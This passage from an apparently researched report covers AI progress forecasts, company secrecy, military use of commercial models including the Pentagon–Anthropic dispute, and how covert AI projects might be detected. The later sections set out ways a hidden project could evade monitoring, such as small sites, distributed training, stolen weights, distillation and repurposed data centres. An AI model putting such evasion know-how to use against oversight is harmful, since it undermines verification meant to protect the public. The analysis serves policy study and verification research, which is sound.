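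A small change in such an estimate can move a forecast a long way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the milestone is two years away at the old pace of research. The speed-up might stay constant, or it might double with every year's worth of old-pace progress, because better AI does better research. The time left, in months, would then be:

| Speed-up now | If it stays constant | If it keeps growing |
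|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 22 | 12 |
| 1.4 times | 17 | 9 |
| 2 times | 12 | 6.5 |
| 2.9 times | 8 | 4.5 |

All four starting values are estimates from METR's analysis of Anthropic. The two-year distance is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real one. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, which favours the right-hand column. But it wasn't confident of this, and Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence.

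DeepMind's steady index is a reason to doubt that every company is speeding up, but it is weaker evidence against the forecast, because only one company has to reach the milestone. The AECI's focus on tasks with clear answers is a stronger objection. If research also requires judgement that such tasks don't test, Anthropic may be further from replacing its best researchers than its scores suggest.

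### Hiding progress and exaggerating it

A company that is ahead may want to hide its progress to keep rivals from copying its methods or speeding up, and to avoid alarming regulators. But a company that needs money has a reason to seem closer to advanced AI than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have had both motives in 2026, since they have been preparing to sell shares while asking for a slower race.

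There is good evidence that companies can hide their progress, at least for a time. Anthropic was using Model 2 before the public knew it existed, and outsiders saw a clear acceleration only when METR added unreleased models to the public ones. Secrecy can also make a company look stronger than it is. For almost three years, OpenAI kept quiet about how little its pretraining was improving, while investors paid for ever larger data centres.

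Outright exaggeration is harder to establish. In the spring, Pachocki promised large improvements. That could have been a sales pitch, but OpenAI's later models did improve greatly. A staff member's claim to be 12 times as productive may be sincere and still be weak evidence of the company's progress, because faster coding doesn't make experiments finish 12 times as fast. Investors can sue a listed company over a false statement of fact, but US law gives considerable protection to forecasts with suitable warnings. A filing is therefore better evidence of what a company has spent than of what it expects to build.

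The best protection against a company exaggerating its progress is a result that outsiders can check, such as a mathematical proof or a high score on a test that somebody else keeps secret. Such results don't help much if the company is hiding its progress, since it can decline to show its best work.

Some secrecy is justified. A thief who got a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a rival who learned the training methods could build a similar model faster. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China.

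Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave similar reasons for the redactions in METR's report. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have been commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster.

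His argument is strongest for details of methods. A rival can learn from a curve of test scores or losses that progress is possible and roughly how fast, but not how to achieve it. OpenAI acknowledged that its loss record would give competitors a clearer picture of its position and published it anyway. Anthropic published its own less than two weeks later. Companies can therefore release at least some of what they keep confidential without serious harm to their competitive position.

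## Military development of AI

There is no public evidence of a military laboratory far ahead of the companies in AI. As far as open sources show, the American and Chinese armed forces both rely on general-purpose models that companies trained. A more advanced military laboratory could exist without the public knowing, because the law protects many military secrets and armed forces, unlike companies, have no customers or investors to impress by revealing what they have built.

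People use "military AI" to refer to three activities. An armed force can buy a company's model and perhaps train it further on military data. It can build a narrow system for one job, such as finding vehicles in drone video. Or it can train its own frontier model.

| Activity | Public evidence in the United States | Public evidence in China |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or adapting companies' models | Contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI; use on classified networks | Tenders that mention DeepSeek; a small military chatbot built on Meta's Llama |
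| Building narrow weapons and intelligence systems | Extensive, including the Maven intelligence platform and drones | Extensive, including target recognition and intelligence analysis |
| Training a frontier model | None | None |

### The Pentagon's strategy

The clearest public statement of American policy is a six-page AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race in which speed wins, and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Hegseth was writing mainly about how quickly troops get AI tools, but his instruction covers both report-drafting tools, whose flaws endanger nobody, and AI agents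 that help commanders plan and carry out attacks.

The strategy sets up seven projects. Three are for fighting and cover new tactics, AI agents for managing battles, and simulations. Two are for intelligence and deterrence, and the last two give AI tools to the department's three million staff. None involves training a general-purpose model. Hegseth wants to draw on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private companies are investing in AI.

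He also wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This target suggests that the department doesn't have better models of its own, but the strategy has a classified annex, so a secret project is still possible.

In the defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AI that matches humans across most tasks. The committee must study where the technology is going, what rival countries are doing, and how the military should adopt and control such systems. Its report is due by the end of January 2027. The act doesn't require the Pentagon to build advanced AI.

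### Company models on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Each contract is too small to pay for a new frontier model. At $2 per chip per hour, $200 million would rent 100,000 H100s for about six weeks, half the time one of the largest recent training runs would need.

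By May 2026 the War Department had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks that carry information classified as secret and above. The companies were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for everyday work, had 1.7 million users by July.

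The number of users is weak evidence of how much the models help. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email. This account doesn't suggest that the military is ahead of the public, though it may not be typical, since the department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform.

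The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of company models on military secrets such as surveillance reports. MIT Technology Review first reported the plan in March 2026. The training would take place in secure data centres, and company staff would rarely see the data. The public might never learn what such a model could do, but its developer would have a good idea of how capable it was, since most of its general ability would still come from the company's pretraining.

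### Chips of its own

*Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal, a programme to buy AI supercomputers and build highly secure, government-owned data centres. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts the request for government-owned AI infrastructure at $46 billion, which probably includes AI Arsenal.

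An AI data centre costs very roughly $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt of electrical power, including chips. At that price, the Pentagon could buy about one gigawatt, six or seven times the power that 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis need. That would be enough to train a frontier model, but officials have not announced plans to train one, and the department could instead use the data centre only to run models that companies had trained.

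Congress has not approved the $46 billion. It is part of a $350 billion package that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes, but only until they lose control of Congress in January. House appropriators, also led by Republicans, called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated".

Two recent announcements make the Pentagon's AI plans sound more ambitious than the evidence supports. In September Trump suggested creating an "AI Force" similar to the Space Force, according to Graham (2026), in *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’*. The Pentagon's AI office has also been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, but the name comes from Trump's order to all federal agencies and isn't evidence of a new project. A more important change is that the office no longer gives the public the kind of information it used to, and experts are asking it to do so again, according to Vincent (2026),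 in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### What China's contracts show

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its contracts. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 of its AI contracts from 2020. Many were for narrow tasks: analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would fail, conducting information warfare, and helping drones and other vehicles navigate and recognise targets. The researchers estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI.

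In 2025 the same centre published a study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. The notices listed 1,560 different winners. State-owned defence companies were still important, but most organisations that won more than one contract were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Like the Pentagon, the PLA seems to be buying AI from a wide range of companies and adapting it.

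Chinese military researchers have also adapted general-purpose models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a chatbot called ChatBIT by training a version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. The model had 13 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3. Reuters later found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download.

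Published contracts are good evidence of what the PLA buys openly, but they would be unlikely to reveal a secret training project, which a state laboratory could carry out without publishing a contract. The PLA also has experience with very large computers, since its National University of Defense Technology developed Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016.

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are seeking superintelligence. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that China's announced spending on AI infrastructure, about $250 billion after adjusting for local prices, could be the first step towards a national superintelligence project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race for superintelligence. The spending is consistent with either view, since China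 would need the same data centres to run ordinary AI services for its more than one billion people.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

According to Anthropic, its model Claude became the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks in June 2024. Claude later became part of Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. By early 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted two exceptions.

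Harris and Cho give Anthropic's reasons in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The company did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It also considered mass surveillance of Americans a violation of their fundamental rights. In *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*, Thubron quotes a Pentagon official's reply that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command".

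On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. Officials normally use that label for companies from hostile countries.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that all the work in Maven had moved months earlier. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran at the end of September, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped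 using Claude.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found the label invalid under one law and an unconstitutional punishment for the company's public statements.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one.

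The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited one agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic said would violate its terms of use. The majority accepted that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, and held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

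The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

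A company's terms of use are a weak limit on military AI if the military can switch to a supplier with looser ones. Some other suppliers set limits too. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits resemble the exceptions Anthropic wanted. How much they restrict the Pentagon depends on their exact wording and on who decides whether a use breaks them.

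The dispute is also good evidence that the Pentagon had no model of its own comparable to the one it was using. Michael called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The department took more than seven months to stop using that model, and it turned to other companies for replacements. A military that had built such a model itself could have switched more easily.

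### Laws that leave the military out

Most of the binding rules on frontier models don't apply to armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to the public and to an army, the Act still covers its civilian use. A model that a European defence ministry trained for itself would almost certainly be exempt.

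The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. It also lets governments exempt work that protects national security, as long as that work respects international law and democratic institutions.

American states can't regulate the federal armed forces, but their laws do cover a company that trains a frontier model and sells it to the Pentagon. China's rules on generative AI cover services for the public, so they don't apply to a model that only the Chinese military uses.

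### Rules on weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when the military urgently needs a weapon.

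The directive is a department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress. Hegseth's AI strategy requires officials to align existing AI policies with it, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It's unclear whether that board could waive the weapons reviews. The directive's 2023 version was still the basis for these reviews in mid-2026.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the reviews into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the defence authorization act for 2027. The draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop them and records of how they select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

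The draft would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. It also urges the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work reliably, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

These provisions are not yet law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that in mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate and pass a final act. Even if they keep every provision, the rules would apply only to weapons and military uses of AI. The Pentagon could train a general-purpose model without breaking them, and would face a review only when it put the model in a weapon.

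### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. They have until the end of 2026 to agree on what an international agreement might contain. They decide by consensus, so any country can block a result. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a UN committee for a resolution supporting the work, while the United States, Russia and three others voted against it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force.

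A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, produces voluntary declarations. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported the first declaration in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China didn't. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the third, in Spain in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China did. The two leading AI powers appear to have become less willing to accept even non-binding limits.

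In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Neither statement includes a way to check compliance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* casts doubt on whether every nuclear power would hold to such a limit. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and argues that automation might appeal to weaker countries that are losing ground.

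These talks could prevent some terrible uses of AI, but they would not slow the race to build it, because a country could accept human control of nuclear weapons, a ban on fully autonomous weapons and every REAIM declaration and still train a superintelligence.

### Could a military get there first?

Companies now have most of what advanced AI requires, though people reasonably suspect that military research might lead the way, as it did with nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation. A 2025 Epoch AI dataset of AI supercomputers covers only a small part of the world's total and could miss secret machines, but in it companies owned about 80% of the computing power, up from 40% in 2019.

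Most researchers with recent experience training frontier models work at companies, for pay that no army can match. They have a lot of unpublished knowledge, such as which methods failed. A government project could buy chips faster than it could acquire this knowledge, unless it recruited whole teams.

Money is less of an obstacle, because the Pentagon could afford one large site if Congress approved the $46 billion request. In October 2025 the US Energy Department, which also builds nuclear warheads, announced a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for a laboratory in Illinois. A government can therefore assemble the hardware, although the department did not keep this machine secret and intended it for scientific research.

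In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as humans. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project might work, interviewing more than 100 specialists. They found that the important research was happening in private laboratories and that the government knew little about it. One former researcher told them that officials didn't "really know what's going on in the labs". The government may know more now, because they wrote before the June 2026 order invited companies to show officials some models early. Harris and Harris favour a stronger government role, but their account of 2025 makes it unlikely that a secret American project was already ahead.

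They also warned that building secure data centres and supply chains would take years. A military starting from nothing today would probably be too late if advanced AI arrives within a year or two, but would have time to catch up if it takes another decade.

A military could be the first to use an advanced AI system even if it didn't train the system itself. Most simply, a company could give it early access. According to the BBC's sources, Pentagon staff used Anthropic's Mythos models during the dispute, although the company had restricted them to selected partners. A government could also take over a company or demand exclusive use of its best model. In China, a 2017 law already requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

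A military could also steal an advanced model. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. They base this partly on interviews with anonymous insiders and redacted details, so outsiders can't judge how far such access goes. A military that stole a model would match the company that trained it, at least until that company finished its next one. To keep up after that, the military would have to keep stealing models or learn to make the same progress itself.

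Over the next few years, a military is much more likely to get advanced AI from a company than to build it alone. If it used an unreleased company model on a classified network, outsiders would know even less about that use than they do about the company's own internal use, and almost none of the rules on frontier models would apply to what the military did with the model.

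## Whether a wholly secret project could be detected

A known company can hide a model for a while, but keeping an entire project secret is much harder. The project would need chips, electricity, buildings, cooling and skilled people, and each of these leaves evidence with somebody. A private firm almost certainly couldn't hide all of them at the scale of the largest recent training runs. A government that controls its own police, press and chip factories would have a better chance, though it would still find it easier to hide a data centre's purpose than its existence.

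### Following the chips

Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and even fewer factories can make them. The main ones belong to TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Someone with access to their sales records would notice if an unknown buyer ordered several hundred thousand chips. The public can't see these records, but governments can demand them from companies on their own territory.

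Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, which they doubt would find them all. They also expect distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on the same model, to improve. A project might then not need one enormous building, and even a site with 5,000 chips could matter. Inspectors could start counting chips in known data centres immediately if governments let them in.

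Records of AI chip sales are already incomplete. Outside estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Foreign governments also can't easily check the records of Chinese factories. Sales records are therefore good evidence about a Western company but much weaker evidence about a state with its own chip industry.

### How much electricity it would take

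An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the server around it brings the total to about 1.3 kilowatts. The servers for 100,000 H100s therefore draw about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public database of AI data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment. Cooling and other losses then add between 20% and 40%:

site power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × (1.2 to 1.4)

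Epoch AI puts the cost of a site at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the chips. This gives:

| Chips | Servers | All computing equipment | Whole site | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 150 MW | 180–210 MW | $6 billion |
| 500,000 H100s | 650 MW | 740 MW | 890–1,040 MW | $28 billion |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents, newer chips | – | 220 MW | 260–310 MW | $8 billion |

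The last row uses figures from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for a Google site in Nebraska. In September 2026 the site had an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts of computing equipment by the third quarter of 2028. The power needed for each H100-equivalent would fall by almost two thirds, from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44.

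A site with 500,000 H100s would be among the largest in the world. It would need roughly one gigawatt, as much power as six or seven of the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI estimates at 147 megawatts each. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was using 691 megawatts in late 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A power company would certainly notice a new customer of that size, and a project with its own power station would have to hide that too.

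With the newer chips, the same project would need only about two Abilene buildings. Epoch AI says it misses many data centres under 100 megawatts, but two of these buildings would still be well above that size.

A smaller project could fall below that level. By the arithmetic used earlier, 20,000 H100s on a site drawing about 40 megawatts could repeat one of the largest recent training runs, about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, in about 14 months. Besides the final training run, developers need chips for experiments to work out how to train the model. But a team that already knew the right methods could train a model close to today's frontier in a data centre that is missing from public maps.

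### What satellites and permits show

To identify data centers in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as big, but it has loading bays and trucks instead. Analysts can estimate a site's power use from the number and size of its fans, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat.

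Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building on the Omaha site, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. From these, its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the cooling water flow listed in a permit. Other estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. The method can still go badly wrong if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far more than a building of that size could use.

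Companies in the United States usually need local permits for construction and for diesel generators, which pollute the air. The permits often give the address, the owner and the number of generators. Their availability varies by place, and a government could exempt its own secret site from needing permits or classify them.

Observers have plenty of time to spot a data centre while it is being built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that projects take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Free images from a European satellite are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because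 they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

They had a news report to start from. Searching a whole country without one would be harder, although a government with its own satellites and analysts could search far more thoroughly than a small research group. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, up from about 15% a year earlier. Most of the missing compute is probably not secret, since the database concentrates on large, recent sites and on the United States. But the public can't yet use the database to rule out a hidden project.

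The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests satellite tracking on a site in the United Arab Emirates and on xAI's site in Memphis. At both sites, the images showed activity that didn't match what companies had announced. According to the study, tracking looks promising for sites above 50 to 100 megawatts, but smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities, and no satellite image can show the chips inside a data center of any size.

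### A building does not reveal its purpose

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though it knows the owner, the power and the likely types of chip. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the contracts often don't reveal which buildings they use. The location of the National Security Agency's 65-megawatt data centre in Utah is public, but outsiders don't know what its computers are doing.

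A data centre training a secret model looks the same from above as one answering customers' questions. Its pattern of electricity use might differ, but Scher and Thiergart think power readings alone would be unreliable if a state were trying to deceive its inspectors.

There are also many false leads. GlobeSt mentions "phantom data centers", for which developers apply for electricity without firm plans to build. Suppose an intelligence agency checks 1,000 ordinary data centres and one covert one, using a method that wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It ends up with about ten false suspects alongside the real one, and needs other evidence, usually from a person or an intercepted message, to tell them apart.

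### People who know

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, or thousands if only technical staff at the leading companies are counted. Colleagues notice when several well-known researchers leave for jobs they won't describe. A secret project could recruit less famous people, but they would probably make slower progress.

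Builders, electricians and chip suppliers would also know about the site, but most wouldn't need to know its purpose. If only a few dozen trusted people knew the purpose, a leak would be much less likely than at a company with thousands of employees.

AI may further reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research within several years, and notes that they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. A team that used them would have fewer people who could defect or talk to a journalist. However, it would need more chips to run them, and the extra electricity use would be some evidence of the project.

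### What the verification studies found

Researchers have studied detection mainly to find out whether countries could enforce an agreement on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They treat checking what known data centres are doing and making sure that nobody has hidden ones as separate problems. They then describe six layers of verification:

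- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

Satellite images are less robust than these layers and only supplement them. The devices and sensors need a lot more research before anyone can rely on them, and inspectors can attach them only to chips they have found. The three layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective each would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the people interviewed can lie. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence.

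Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. He ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence work on known suspects, intelligence work to find unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, public orders from leaders to comply, lie detectors and sting operations. He points to an American financial regulator that has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family. A researcher in a police state would need a safe way to report and a safe place to go.

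Several of these mechanisms would require a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but no member has ever used that right. Without an agreement on AI, outsiders would rely mostly on spies, defectors and public evidence. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that take up much physical space.

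He also describes small-scale research that nobody could reliably detect. Around half of the new methods behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments needing fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could do in less than four days. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster to test its ideas.

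### An estimate of a covert project

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 by monitoring each other's chips. The forecasters assume that one side might cheat, and consider a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25% of the roughly 200 million that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029. About half of the 200 million are for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much research compute as the covert one.

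Forecasters quoted in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* estimated, with 80% confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the scenario. That median does not account for the chance of later detection.

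The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would find most of the others through sales records. The forecasters think the two countries could find 98.5% of all chips. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion if it used the remaining 1.5% to build the most dangerous AI it could. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of compute in large data centres that countries could declare.

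The forecasters expect slow progress mainly because a hidden project could run so few experiments. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How Big Could an AI Manhattan Project Get?* found that a national project combining the country's chips could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. A cluster of 500,000 H100s would take about 48 years to complete the same run. A reader of *AI 2040* added that chips may mostly fail after about five years, so a long project would have to keep obtaining new ones, risking exposure each time.

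The forecasters think other countries would very likely discover a project of this size before 2040, especially if lie detectors and methods of monitoring chips improve. But members of their team had different intuitions, and they remain substantially uncertain. The same reader guessed that spies would have an over 70% chance of finding a covert project in a world that had already dismantled its most advanced chip factories.

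All these estimates assume a working agreement, with inspectors and a count of the world's chips. Neither exists in December 2026, so hiding chips would be easier today than in the scenario. But hiding them would achieve less, because the secret project would be competing with companies that had not slowed down.

The forecasters argue that a covert project would be slow in the sense that it would fall far behind the open ones. That doesn't rule out the project building something dangerous by today's standards. With 500,000 H100s, it could repeat one of the largest recent training runs in 17 days.

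### What would make hiding easier

Better algorithms are the biggest threat to detection. If they keep reducing the compute a model needs by two-thirds each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a model that needs 500,000 H100s today would need about 18,500 in three years, and the site would draw less than 40 megawatts. Alexander accepts that a monitoring agreement would stop working once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, which he thinks is a few decades away at most.

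One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a secret team with little compute couldn't find the best methods itself, but it might still read about them or steal them. Better algorithms make it easier to hide a model of fixed ability, but they help less with hiding one that keeps up with the frontier, because everyone else benefits from them too.

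A secret project that stole a trained model would not need a large training run. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that the model's weights may fill several terabytes, but that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. A single copy of a very large model can run on a few dozen chips or fewer, which satellites would not detect. Running hundreds of thousands of copies to do research would still require a large data centre.

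A project can also imitate a stronger model without stealing it, by training a new model on the stronger one's answers. This is called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 to build its R1 model. Distillation reduces the work of building a model but doesn't eliminate it, and the company that owns the stronger model may notice an unusual number of questions.

A secret project could avoid the most visible stage of construction by using an existing building, but fitting it out could still attract attention. When xAI converted an old factory in Memphis, the site needed cooling equipment, a substation and gas turbines, which both analysts and neighbours noticed. A project in an existing data centre would be harder to detect because this equipment is already in place. The owner could switch some of the chips from ordinary business to the secret project without changing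 anything a satellite can see. Some of the staff would have to know, and customers might notice if they suddenly had fewer chips to rent.

### The Manhattan Project

The American effort to build an atomic bomb is the best-known example of a huge secret project. According to AI Frontiers, it employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. Its main laboratory, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, opened in 1943 and appeared on no maps. Staff could not talk about their work at home, and security officers monitored their contact with the outside world. The project cost about $2 billion, and most Americans first heard of it on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

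Some outsiders had noticed the Manhattan Project much earlier. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, asked about the project's factories until the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. A Cleveland newspaper published an article about the mysterious town at Los Alamos in March 1944.

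Soviet intelligence learned far more from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman hinted at it to him in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. The project was therefore hidden from the public and much of Congress, but not from the foreign government with the strongest interest in finding out. Harris and Harris suspect that Chinese intelligence has similar access to American AI laboratories today.

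Flyorov's clue would be less useful now because AI companies have all become more secretive for commercial reasons. A researcher who stops publishing has probably joined one of them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

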